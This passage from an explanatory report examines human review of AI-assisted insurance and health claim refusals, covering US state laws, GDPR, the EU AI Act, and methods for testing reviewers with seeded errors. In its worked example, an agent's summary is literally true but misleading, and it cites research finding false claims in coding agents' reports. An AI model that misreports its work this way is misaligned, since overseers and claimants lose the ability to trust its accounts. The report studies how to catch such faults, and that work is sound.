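Critics of insurers often cite the share of appealed refusals that insurers overturn. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of appealed prior authorization refusals in 2023 and 80.7% in 2024. This does not mean that four in five refusals were wrong.

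In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 115 of every 1,000 refusals, and insurers overturned about 93 of those 115. Nobody appealed the other 885, so any estimate of the total number of wrong refusals depends almost entirely on what one assumes about them.

| Assumed share of unappealed refusals that an appeal would overturn | Total per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 93 |
| 20% | 270 |
| 50% | about 535 |
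| 80.7%, as among those appealed | 807 |

The first and last rows are both unlikely, but between them lies a very wide range, which the appeal figures can't narrow.

Some corrections also don't count as appeals. For example, when a doctor resubmits a PxDx claim with a different diagnosis code and Cigna pays it, the first refusal may have been as mistaken as one overturned on appeal.

The share of refusals that people appeal also limits how many errors an insurer can find by waiting for appeals. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a refusal from PxDx. For the nerve test, this would mean about 890 appeals a year out of 17,800 refusals, and an insurer relying on appeals would hear nothing about the other 16,900 or so.

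Appeals are more useful when examined individually. For each refusal it overturns, an insurer could record where the decisive evidence was when the reviewer signed. If it was on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer missed a visible error. If it was in the claim file but not in the package, the insurer should change what the package contains. If it arrived only with the appeal, the reviewer could have caught the problem only by returning the claim and asking for more evidence. Sorting overturned refusals this way can show which fixes to try first.

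### Whether software "denies" claims

Insurers make several points when they say that software doesn't deny care. Cigna points out that PxDx is used after treatment, so only payment is in dispute. It adds that doctors in its network shouldn't bill patients for refused claims, so the doctor should bear the loss. But van Terheyden received a bill. The argument also doesn't apply to ongoing care. If an insurer stops paying for a nursing facility, the patient may have to leave or pay privately.

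The second point, that a person makes the decision, is formally correct for PxDx, since a medical director signs each refusal and could decline to. But the software determines which claims reach the doctor, what the doctor sees, and which answer is already waiting for a signature. Claims whose codes match are paid without a doctor's review, and the rest reach the doctor as refusals.

Cigna's plans for the nerve test support this reply. The company estimated the number of refusals before its medical directors had reviewed any of those claims, apparently by working out which claims would fail to match the list. That estimate makes sense only if the doctors seldom disagree with the software. Careful doctors would also seldom disagree with a very accurate rule, so the estimate doesn't prove rubber-stamping. But it does suggest that the number of refusals depended mainly on what Cigna put on the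 list, and only slightly on the doctors' review of each claim.

Cigna responds that PxDx identified only claims the company was entitled to refuse, and it quotes ProPublica's own article in support. The quoted sentence is weak evidence because it comes from a passage describing the views of Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system. If Cigna is right, the patients lost nothing they were owed, whoever made the decisions. Testing this would require reading the medical files behind a random sample of the refusals.

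An agent has more influence over a decision than the PxDx matching software did. PxDx passed on codes that the treating doctor had chosen, whereas an agent selects the evidence, describes it and drafts the letter. In the invented food claim, a person signs the refusal, but the agent chose the suburb for the weather search and left the power cut out of the summary. The insurer could still truthfully tell the household that a human reviewer had made the final decision.

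## What the law counts as human review

The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth rely on promises in their insurers' own documents. Insurers and benefit agencies must also follow laws on who may refuse a claim and how, and these laws differ widely in what they require of that person. Some require only that a person, or a person with a particular licence, take part. Others require the person to use independent judgement, look at the claimant's records or have the power to change the result. A few also require records that would let a regulator check whether the review happened as intended.

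### Which refusals the American rules cover

Most American rules on human review apply only when a health insurer refuses treatment or payment as medically unnecessary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) points out that the state laws don't necessarily cover administrative refusals, such as those made because the plan excludes the treatment.

Refusals for incomplete paperwork can be hard to separate from refusals on medical grounds. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, describes one state whose system automatically refuses incomplete requests, tells the provider why and asks for a new submission. This is a sensible use of software, but an agent that can't find a document could report either that the request is incomplete or that the patient doesn't need the treatment. The patient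 waits in both cases, but only the second report would bring in a doctor.

State laws also leave out a large group of patients. Many American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. A federal law, ERISA, exempts these plans from most state insurance laws, and KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in such a plan. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when AI takes part. The department brought a case against a large plan administrator that had allegedly refused claims in bulk without evaluating each one. The administrator settled and set up a fund for the patients. The case shows that federal law can reach bulk refusals, but it leaves open how much review would have been enough.

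A refused claim for spoiled food involves no medical judgement, so none of the medical rules would apply to it. The nearest American equivalent is a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, adopted in 2023. It covers all state-regulated insurance, including the handling and payment of claims, and at least 25 states have issued guidance based on it. It instructs insurers to adopt written policies and controls for their AI systems and confirms that regulators can ask for the results of validation, testing and audits. These duties concern how a company manages AI and don't specify what a reviewer has to read before approving a refusal. The association is also piloting an evaluation tool in 2026, which MACPAC describes as a way for state regulators to identify how insurers use AI and where that use is vulnerable.

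Florida may have come close to a broader rule with HB 527, a bill on human review of claim denials. Reports conflict on whether it passed, and according to at least one, it failed in the state Senate. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight, doesn't include HB 527 in its list of 2026 enactments, but the list covers only health care and ends in early May.

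### A qualified person

The most common requirement is that someone with the right training take part in a refusal. When a Medicare Advantage plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations* requires "a physician or other appropriate health care professional" to review the decision before the plan issues it.

The Medicaid rules are looser. For private plans that run Medicaid coverage, federal regulations require that an "individual" with "appropriate expertise" make the decision. MACPAC notes that "individual" implies a human, but that the regulation doesn't explicitly prohibit software from issuing refusals. No equivalent rule exists where a state pays providers directly. In June 2026 MACPAC recommended that the federal government close both gaps. Its proposed guidance would require a person with suitable expertise to "review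 and authorize" every refusal on medical grounds, including those proposed by an automated system. The recommendations aren't binding until the government acts on them.

By December 2025, seven states had laws on automation in prior authorization, and MACPAC counts six that require a human to review every refusal. More followed in 2026. Georgia's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows AI to take part in the decision but prohibits a refusal unless a licensed provider has reviewed and approved it, according to Silverboard and colleagues. In Illinois, the reviewer must be a "clinical peer".

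Relevant qualifications help a reviewer notice what is missing from a package. A spinal surgeon may be more likely than a dermatologist to wonder why a summary doesn't mention a scan. But qualifications don't ensure a careful review, since the medical directors who signed PxDx refusals in batches were all doctors. If a rule requires review by a physician but doesn't describe what the review must involve, insurers have no minimum standard to meet and regulators have little to test.

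### Independent judgement

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorization request on grounds of medical necessity. During the review, the director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

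The word "individually" is the easiest part to apply. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds has not reviewed them individually in any ordinary sense. The ban on relying "solely" on a recommendation is much weaker than it sounds, because a director who considers an agent's summary and agrees with it can claim to have added their own judgement. The law also requires review of the denial but doesn't mention the patient's records. If the denial consists of an agent's findings and a draft letter, a director could read both carefully without ever seeing the evidence.

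MACPAC lists Arizona among the states whose laws cover only AI-based tools, but the enacted law never mentions AI. An earlier House version stated that artificial intelligence "may not be used to deny a claim" on medical grounds, but the Arizona Legislature dropped that sentence before passing the bill. *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), from the Arizona Medical Association, which introduced the bill, still presents the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. The enacted wording has roughly that effect. One advantage over the earlier version is that it applies equally to an agent, a code-matching rule like PxDx and a nurse's recommendation, so an insurer gains nothing by arguing that its software isn't AI, as Cigna did.

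Utah's SB 319 comes closer to addressing deference explicitly. According to Silverboard and colleagues, health professionals will have to base refusals on their own medical judgement, separate from the AI's recommendation and not dictated by it. The law takes effect in January 2027. Read strictly, "separate" could require professionals to form a view before seeing the recommendation. It could also mean only that they are free to disagree with it, as Cigna's medical directors were.

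### Access to the file

Under *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI system or other software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may determine medical necessity, and must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

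In Arizona the director reviews the denial, while in California the professional reviews the patient's history. A patient in California therefore has a better argument that reading the agent's summary isn't enough. An insurer could still reply that a professional who reads an accurate summary of the history has considered the history. But that reply depends on the summary being accurate, and the professional can't know that without opening at least part of the file.

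Indiana's HB 1271 leaves less room for this argument. It concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed. According to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*, an insurer may not downcode a claim on medical grounds based solely on an automated tool unless a person has first reviewed the patient's medical record. Accounts of the law differ on who may do the review. Mondaq refers to any human employee or contractor, while Silverboard and colleagues refer to a health care professional. Under Mondaq's account, a claims clerk who reviews the record might comply, but a surgeon who reads only the summary would not.

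Washington's SB 5395 requires human reviewers to evaluate each patient's clinical history, the provider's recommendations and the patient's circumstances, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. The law took effect in June 2026 and resembles California's.

Medicare's guidance, by contrast, concerns what the decision is based on. In February 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage plans that they could use algorithms and AI to assist with coverage decisions. But under the guidance, as quoted by the AAMC, an association of American medical schools and teaching hospitals, an algorithm "would not be compliant" if it based coverage decisions on a larger data set instead of the individual patient's history, the physician's recommendations or clinical notes. Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* explains that a refusal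 on medical grounds still has to be an individualized determination.

This rule fits a predictive program such as nH Predict but fits an agent less well. An agent that reads one patient's 300 pages of records bases its recommendation on that patient, even if it overlooks the page that matters and reports having read everything. California's SB 1120, which prohibits tools from relying "solely on a group dataset", has the same limitation. Regulators wrote these provisions to prevent decisions based on comparing a patient with other people, but an agent can make its typical errors, such as checking the wrong document, even when its review is fully individualized.

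### Power to change the result

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

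If any human signature sufficed, companies could easily avoid a rule that applies only to decisions based "solely" on automation. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 therefore require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This standard covers most of what the American laws require separately, and it is the clearest about the reviewer's power to change a decision. Reviewers have little real authority if they can overrule an agent in theory but their pay depends on not doing so, so the evaluation and pay records that UnitedHealth had to hand over would be relevant evidence under this standard.

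Article 22 also applies outside medicine. The guidelines give the denial of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect, and an insurer that refuses a claim denies the household a payment under a contract. If the invented food claim arose in an EU country, the household could at least argue that a reviewer who approved the refusal from its one-line summary was not meaningfully involved.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would lose the protection of Article 22 whenever one company calculated the score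 and another refused the application.

An agent's recommended refusal looks like a stronger case than a score, because the agent supplies both the answer and the evidence for it. But the ruling concerned two separate organisations, and it's uncertain how far it extends to an insurer that runs its own agent. The ruling would fit more closely where the insurer buys the recommendation from an outside company.

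The test also differs from rubber-stamping because it depends on how heavily the decision-maker relies on the machine, whether or not the machine is right. An insurer with a very accurate agent and a reviewer who always follows it could still be making automated decisions, but a claimant would struggle to prove this from approval rates alone.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". In judging this, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act is more permissive than the EU rule. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they inform the person and offer a way to object and to have a human intervene, though the limits are tighter for sensitive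 information such as health records. A British insurer may have less reason to assign a nominal reviewer to every food claim, because it can automate the decision openly and provide a real reviewer for those who object. Since few people contest refusals, that reviewer would see only a small share of the mistakes.

### The EU's rules for the system itself

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Other articles require automatic logs and oblige the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

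The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. In insurance, it includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. It doesn't list claims handling by private insurers, so a European version of Project Nemo would probably fall outside Article 14, while a welfare office's agent would fall within it. A welfare office might claim an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work. The exemption is harder to claim if the agent also proposes refusing a benefit, and it is unavailable if the system profiles people.

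These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses on the list, including public benefits.

Awareness is a modest requirement, since even physicians trained in AI literacy reasoned less accurately when the AI's advice contained planted errors. The logs may help claimants more, because they record what the system did whether or not the overseer was paying attention.

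### What insurers have to record

American laws require several kinds of record, but most document the refusal rather than the review. In California, a written refusal to a provider must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so that the treating doctor can call to contest it. This is a practical check because a professional who never opened the file would have trouble answering questions about it. Arizona already required a medical director to sign each written refusal of prior authorization and explain the reasons, according to a summary by the Arizona Legislature (2025). An agent can draft such an explanation in seconds, so a well-reasoned letter is no longer evidence that the signer did any reasoning. Arizona's HB 2175 added no record-keeping duty.

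Newer laws require statistics and declarations. Silverboard and colleagues describe three of them:

- Maryland's insurers have to report every quarter how many refusals they issued, for which services, and whether AI or other software took part. The state's insurance commissioner may investigate a significant increase.
- Washington's have to report how many prior authorization requests they refused with the help of AI.
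- Alabama's have to certify once a year that their AI doesn't rely on group data or discriminate, and that they periodically monitor its accuracy.

Maryland's figures could reveal a jump in refusals after an insurer introduces an agent, like the jump Senate investigators reported at UnitedHealth, but they would not show whether the reviewers had read anything. An insurer that used AI to assist in 1,900 of its 2,000 refusals in a quarter would report the same figure whether its doctors studied each file or signed them all without reading them.

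California requires insurers' automated tools to be open to inspection. Its regulator checks compliance during regular on-site surveys and can impose a penalty for each failure. In Texas, the insurance commissioner may audit an automated system at any time, according to KFF. But inspectors can examine only what the insurer has kept. If the software never recorded which documents the reviewer opened, an audit can establish how the tool works and who signed the decision, but not how the reviewer examined the claim.

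In Medicaid, regulators may know little about how health plans use automation. None of the states that MACPAC interviewed had a formal system for overseeing automation in prior authorization. Interviewees said a state might detect a plan's use of automation only if the approval or refusal figures changed noticeably as a result. MACPAC recommends that states use their contracts to require plans to disclose their use of automation, including how they test and oversee the tools.

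### Federal efforts to override the state laws

Some of the state laws may not last. A December 2025 executive order restricted state regulation of AI and set up a task force at the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. KFF reports that the Trump administration later proposed that Congress replace "cumbersome" state laws with a national standard. An earlier attempt in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years failed in 2025.

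As of June 2026, MACPAC reported that Congress had still taken no legislative action. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the state laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. The administration's proposal would let states enforce general consumer protection laws, but KFF says it is unclear whether rules on claims review would survive as such laws.

Arizona's law may be the state law safest from federal preemption, because it regulates what a medical director does and never mentions AI. A federal law against state "AI laws" would have to be drafted quite broadly to reach it. California's SB 1120 could lose its provisions on software and still keep the older rule, in the same section, that only a licensed professional may refuse care on medical grounds. Disclosure rules such as Maryland's look more exposed, because they depend on identifying when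 an insurer used AI.

### A proposal to withhold the summary

All of these laws allow an agent to prepare the refusal that a person then reviews. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending this practice for complex requests. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the complex ones "without an AI tool having curated a summary of the file" and without the tool's recommended refusal.

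Their main reason is that a summary can give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer before they look at the evidence. They also worry that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations to cut costs, and that claims staff, who often work under extreme time pressure, struggle to detect errors in the AI's output. Many insurers must already have a professional review every refusal, and Mello and colleagues call the result a "toothless" human in the loop. Experiments on radiologists support the concern about preconceived ideas, although they tested recommendations rather than summaries of files.

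Mello and colleagues accept that insurers would save less time. How much less depends on the mix of requests. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, and a person needs five minutes for each of the 700 simple ones and half an hour for each of the 300 complex ones (these figures are invented). Without AI, the work takes about 208 hours. If AI approves the simple requests and its summaries cut the complex ones to ten minutes each, the work takes 50 hours. Under the proposal, AI still approves the simple requests, but people read the other 300 files in full, which takes 150 hours. The insurer keeps just over a third of the time saving, and patients with simple requests still get a quick answer. Patients with complex requests wait longer than they would with summaries, unless the insurer hires more doctors.

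There is still a reasonable case for allowing summaries. Nobody reads 400 pages perfectly, and a doctor with half an hour to do it will skim. The law students who checked debt cases did better with an assistant that quoted the relevant passages and linked to the original page, even though it also recommended an answer. A ban on summaries would remove that help as well as the harm. MACPAC cites the Stanford group's warning that the way a request is presented can bias reviewers towards agreeing, but its recommendation would still allow automated systems to propose refusals if a qualified person reviews and authorises each one.

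Withholding the summary wouldn't make the reviewer entirely independent either. If software approves every request it classifies as simple, a doctor who receives one of the others knows that the software did not approve it. That is still a hint, though a weaker one than a finished refusal letter. Under WISeR, physicians in Texas later approved more than half of the requests that had not been approved at first.

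The proposal treats the agent's summary and its recommended refusal together, but the case against the recommendation is stronger. An index of the file, with each fact linked to its page, saves much of the reading time and can be checked, though the doctor would still need access to the whole file because an index can omit the decisive page. A recommended refusal saves less time, since a doctor who has seen the evidence can usually decide quickly, and it is the part most likely to anchor the doctor's judgment. An insurer could provide the index first and reveal the recommendation only after the doctor has recorded a view. It could also withhold both the index and the recommendation for a random sample of complex requests and compare how often doctors refuse with and without the agent's help, which would provide evidence that both sides lack.

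An attestation would be a poor way to enforce whichever version a regulator chose, because the insurer would be reporting on its own procedures, just as an agent does when it writes "weather check completed". The regulator would need the software's logs to know whether the summary had stayed off the reviewer's screen.

### A reviewer who reads only the summary

An invented case shows how the rules differ. A patient's doctor asks a health insurer to approve spinal surgery, which the insurer covers only after six weeks of physiotherapy. The insurer's AI agent goes through the patient's 180-page file but misses a letter from the physiotherapist on page 112. It reports "no record of physiotherapy; criteria not met" and attaches a refusal letter. A medical director who is a spinal surgeon reads the summary, knows that the criterion is medically sound, and signs the letter after a minute without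 opening the file.

| Demand | Example | Has she met it? | What could prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person takes part | MACPAC's proposed guidance | Yes, on a loose reading of "review" | Her signature |
| Qualification | Medicare Advantage rule | Yes | Her licence and specialty |
| Independent judgement | Arizona's HB 2175 | Arguable | Her view, recorded before she saw the recommendation |
| Access to the file | California's SB 1120 | Probably not | A log of the pages she opened |
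| Power to change the result | EU guidelines | Yes, if she is free to disagree | Her past overrides, and how the insurer treated them |
| A record of the refusal | California's naming rule | Yes | The letter |

The director meets the requirements that are easiest to prove. The patient's lawyer would concentrate on the other two. She has a respectable defence on one of these, independent judgement, because she applied her own knowledge to the criterion and found it sound, so she didn't rely "solely" on the agent. Her mistake was about whether there was a letter on page 112, which medical judgement couldn't have told her.

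Her case is much weaker on access to the file. She reviewed the patient's history, in California's sense, only through the agent's account of it, and she did not consider all the relevant data, which the EU guidelines expect. If the insurer had downcoded a claim in Indiana based only on the agent's finding, it would have broken the law even if the finding had been correct.

But this might go unnoticed, because the letter to the patient would be the same if she had read all 180 pages and overlooked the physiotherapist. To tell the two cases apart, the insurer would have to keep the package as she saw it and log which documents she opened and when. The log could prove that she did not open page 112, but not that she read the pages she did open. A reviewer who knows about the log could click through the file without reading it before signing.

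Independent judgement is even harder to enforce, because no log records why a reviewer agreed with the agent. If the reviewer notes her own view before seeing the recommendation, an inspector can see whether she changed it. Otherwise the inspector has to look at her decisions over many cases, including some in which the insurer knows the agent was wrong.

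## Reviewing one package step by step, and testing the reviewer

None of these laws specifies how a reviewer should check a package. The refused food claim for A$420 is small enough to follow from start to finish. The claim is invented, as are the dates, records and review times added here.

### Reading the claim before the recommendation

The reviewer reads the claim form before opening the agent's package. The household writes that a storm cut the power at 4 pm on Tuesday 10 February and that the power came back at noon the next day. They filed the claim on Saturday 14 February, with a list of the spoiled food.

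Before opening the package, the reviewer notes what would have to be true for the insurer to refuse. Any one of these would be enough:

- The policy was not in force on 10 February.
- The wording that applied that day doesn't cover food spoiled in a power cut caused by severe weather.
- No severe weather reached the area around the time the power failed.
- The household did not lose the food, or the claim is dishonest.

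This takes about a minute, and an insurer could print most of the list in advance because the conditions are the same for every food claim. The reviewer adds only the date and address. Those details matter because "no matching event" includes neither, and someone who reads that phrase first will probably assume it refers to the right day.

To write the list, the reviewer only has to decide what evidence would justify a refusal. The physicians and online participants in the experiments had to do more, because they committed to a verdict before seeing the machine's. A reviewer can't tell from a claim form whether there was a storm, so a verdict at this stage would be a guess. The case for this step rests on reasoning, since no published experiment appears to have tested it on claims.

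### Taking each finding to its source

The reviewer now opens the package and matches each finding with the document or record behind it.

| Finding | Source | Supports refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy active | Policy record for 10 February | No |
| Cover confirmed | Policy wording in force that day | No |
| No matching event | The agent's weather search | Yes |
| No fraud signs | The agent's fraud checks | No |

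Three of the four findings favour the household, so the reviewer starts with the fourth, which concerns the weather. A refusal that rests on one ground fails if that ground is wrong, whereas a payment requires every finding to be right. A refusal can therefore be quicker to test, provided the package identifies the ground.

The trace has one line for the search:

`weather search | suburb: as on claim | date: 14 February | severe events: 0`

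The agent had searched the weather for the right suburb but used the date the household filed the claim, 14 February, instead of the date of the loss. The summary was literally accurate, because the agent did complete a weather check and there was no severe weather that day. In the earlier classification of faults, this is a check on the wrong input.

A reviewer could not have learned this from the summary, which would have read the same if the agent had searched 10 February and found a calm day. The line from the trace shows the date the agent searched, but a reviewer would catch the mistake only by comparing that date with the claim form.

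The refusal might still be right despite the agent's wrong date, if a search for the correct date also finds nothing. The reviewer repeats the search for 10 February and finds a storm with damaging winds at 3:40 pm, twenty minutes before the power failed. The reviewer then checks the policy, the wording and the food list, rejects the refusal and pays the A$420.

Other households may have the same problem. If the agent always uses the filing date, it has searched the wrong day for everyone who filed after the day of the loss, and correcting one package won't fix their claims. The reviewer should report the fault, and the insurer should search its stored traces for every weather query whose date differs from the date of loss. It can then reopen the refusals that relied on those queries.

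### Questions for each part of the package

The same approach works for other claims if the reviewer asks different questions about findings, procedures and the staged action.

The reviewer asks which document supports each finding. For example, a finding of "policy active" needs a policy record for the day of the loss. A current record is not enough if the policy has changed since then.

To review a procedure, the reviewer asks what the agent searched, what input it used and what it didn't check. Asking about the input exposed the fault in this package. It's harder to find out what the agent didn't check, because the trace won't show a source that the agent never opened, such as an outage notice.

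For the staged action, the reviewer asks whether it follows from the findings, what else it will trigger, and whether the insurer can undo it. The refusal letter did follow from the summary, but approving it might also close the file, start the time limit for a complaint and add a refused claim to the household's record. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, assesses an agent by the actions in its normal workflow and those it could plausibly take with its tools and credentials if a control failed. An insurer could apply this by listing everything that happens when a reviewer clicks "approve".

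Yang and colleagues found false claims in coding agents' reports and used them to write four questions for anyone deciding whether to accept an agent's work. They wrote the questions for software, but each has an equivalent in the food claim.

| Question for software | Equivalent in the food claim |
|---|---|
| Which required outcome and conditions has the agent established? | Has it established that there was no severe weather when the power failed? |
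| What does the record actually show? | Does the search result show zero events, or missing data? |
| Does the evidence belong to the named source, object and version? | Does the result belong to this address and the date of loss? |
| What supports the explanation? | What supports the view that the weather did not cause the power cut? |

The third question exposes the fault directly. The first would also expose it if the reviewer remembered to include the date. The third question came from cases such as the health check on an older version of the software.

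Yang and colleagues recommend doing these checks routinely, without waiting for suspicion, and concentrating on the statements that determine the decision. They also propose that an agent state in its report the object the report concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. The weather finding would then read "No severe weather recorded in this suburb on 14 February. The date of loss, 10 February, remains to be checked."

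An agent that confused the two dates might not write that second sentence, but a summary that gave only the date of the search would still have helped. Software should copy that date from the query, because an agent writing it from memory could put down the date of loss. Yang and colleagues describe their ideas as design proposals and have not tested how the ideas affect people's decisions.

### Dividing limited time

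A reviewer can't do all this for every package after a storm. Reviewers should spend most of their time on decisions where a mistake does serious harm and nobody is likely to correct it later. These are refusals, and actions that are hard to reverse, such as ending a patient's nursing care or settling a claim on terms that rule out further payment. Reduced payments also count, because they are partial refusals. If a household claims A$420 and the agent proposes A$250, the insurer would refuse A$170, although its records may show only a payment.

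Burugupalli and colleagues similarly scale the depth of checking to how autonomously the agent acts, how reversible the result is, how transparent the process is, and how much it could affect patients. They treat human review as a control that an organisation has to validate, so having a reviewer doesn't by itself make a use low-risk. Their framework draws on published standards and interviews with 18 experts, and they haven't tested whether it reduces errors.

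Some organisations instead review favourable decisions more closely than rejections. In automated recruitment, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found hiring managers who weighed up the profiles of successful candidates but rejected others with a click because of a low automated score. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated decisions. An insurer whose staff study payments but approve refusals without scrutiny would be making the same mistake.

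Small claims paid in full need less human attention. The insurer can have software choose a random sample for review and pay the rest automatically. Reviewers shouldn't pick the sample, since they might choose easy claims.

Software can also compare every package with its trace. In this claim, comparing only the summary and the trace might reveal nothing wrong, because both describe a completed search with no result and the summary gives no date that the trace could contradict. The software also needs the claim form, so that it can check, without AI, that the date and place of the weather search match those of the loss. An AI detector like the one Yang and colleagues built could look for less predictable faults, but it would also raise some false alarms. Theirs once flagged an installation because the agent hadn't checked afterwards for a file that such installations normally create.

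### A time budget

All this checking could use up the time the agent saved, depending mostly on how many packages are refusals. The figures in the following budget are invented for illustration.

In the earlier storm example, ten reviewers with a combined 70 working hours a day have 3,000 food claims to review. The agent proposes paying 2,700 in full and refusing or reducing the other 300. Deciding a claim from scratch takes 15 minutes, so the whole batch would take 750 hours without the agent.

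| Work | Packages | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of refusals and reductions | 300 | 10 | 50 |
| Random sample of payments (5%) | 135 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Payments flagged by software (2%) | 54 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 489 | | 68 |

The reviewers finish within the day, and the insurer still saves 682 of the 750 hours, or about 91%. Giving all 3,000 packages 84 seconds each would take about as long, 70 hours, but the 300 refusals would get only 7 of those hours, compared with 50 under this plan.

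In exchange, the insurer lets about 2,500 payments go out without a person checking them. At A$50 an hour, a six-minute check costs A$5. If 2% of payments are not owed at all and the average payment is A$250, the insurer also loses an average of A$5 on each unchecked payment. Reviewers would miss some of the errors, so checking all the payments would pay for itself only if the error rate were above 2%. An insurer that has promised customers a human decision on every claim could not use this plan without changing that promise.

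The plan works less well if the agent refuses more claims. With 1,000 refusals and 2,000 payments, the same rules require about 180 hours, or more than two and a half days for ten reviewers. The insurer would still save 76% of the original time, but some households would wait longer for an answer. The insurer would also have a reason to stop the agent from proposing weak refusals, because each one would take a reviewer ten minutes.

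### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The budget assumes that ten minutes is enough for a reviewer to find the faults. An insurer can test this with seeded errors.

To seed this claim's fault in a test package, the insurer would take an old storm claim it had correctly paid and run the agent's weather search with the filing date. The agent would then write its own summary and refusal letter. Changing the search is better than editing the summary, because an edited summary might contradict the trace in a way that a real one would not. The package goes into the ordinary queue, but the insurer must disable the staged action so that no refusal goes out if the reviewer misses the fault.

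The insurer also has to count how often reviewers stop sound packages, since someone who returned everything would catch every seeded error. It should record the reason for each stop, because a reviewer who returns the package for a missing receipt has not noticed the wrong date.

The seeded faults have to resemble those the agent makes. If the insurer seeds only errors that show on the reviewer's screen, it measures how well reviewers catch visible errors, which is only one of the two factors in the simple formula for the error left after review. Reviewers could score 100% while most real errors never reached the screen. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test for companies that develop AI, in which they would place flaws throughout the agents' activity and count how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers.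 For an insurer, this would mean seeding payments as well as refusals, including payments that no person would normally see.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Catching all 30 seeded errors in a test is a good result, but it doesn't show that a reviewer catches everything. If the reviewer misses each error independently with probability *m*, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − *m*)³⁰. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors would still get a perfect score about 4% of the time. At a miss rate of 9.5%, the chance of a perfect score is 5%, so a perfect score rules out only miss rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence.

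| Seeded errors, all caught | Miss rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A few misses make the range much wider. If the reviewer misses 3 of 30, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as about 24%.

These limits apply only to the kinds of error in the test. Testing a reviewer on 30 packages with a wrong search date doesn't measure how often the reviewer would notice that the agent never looked for an outage notice. If the 30 errors are spread among ten reviewers, the result describes the group and can hide one person who approves everything. A reviewer who handled 300 packages a day, with one seeded error in every hundred, would see 30 seeded errors in ten working days. On the slower schedule in the time budget, it would take much longer.

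The proportion of seeded errors also affects the result. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a research review, people detect fewer targets when targets are rare, appearing in 2% of images rather than 50%, for example. They become less willing to report a target, so their false alarms fall too, and they decide more quickly that no target is present. Searching an image is different from reading a claim, but an insurer that put errors in half of its test packages would probably overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch in ordinary work. Putting errors in one package in a hundred would change that work much less.

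### What airports learned from seeding

Airport security has used seeded errors for years. In the United States, a system called Threat Image Projection adds pictures of guns, explosives and other threats to X-ray images of passengers' real bags. The screener should report the threat, and then learns that it was a test. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that screeners who identify less than a target percentage of these images in a month must take remedial training. Officials also use the results to replace images that almost everyone finds and to check whether those that many people miss are unrealistically hard.

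Seeding may improve people's detection of real targets as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a benefit from mixing known test targets in with ordinary images in laboratory searches, and its four experiments also examine whether the benefit extends to targets unlike the test ones. If seeding has the same effect on claims reviewers, the detection rate measured during a test will be higher than the rate after the insurer stops testing.

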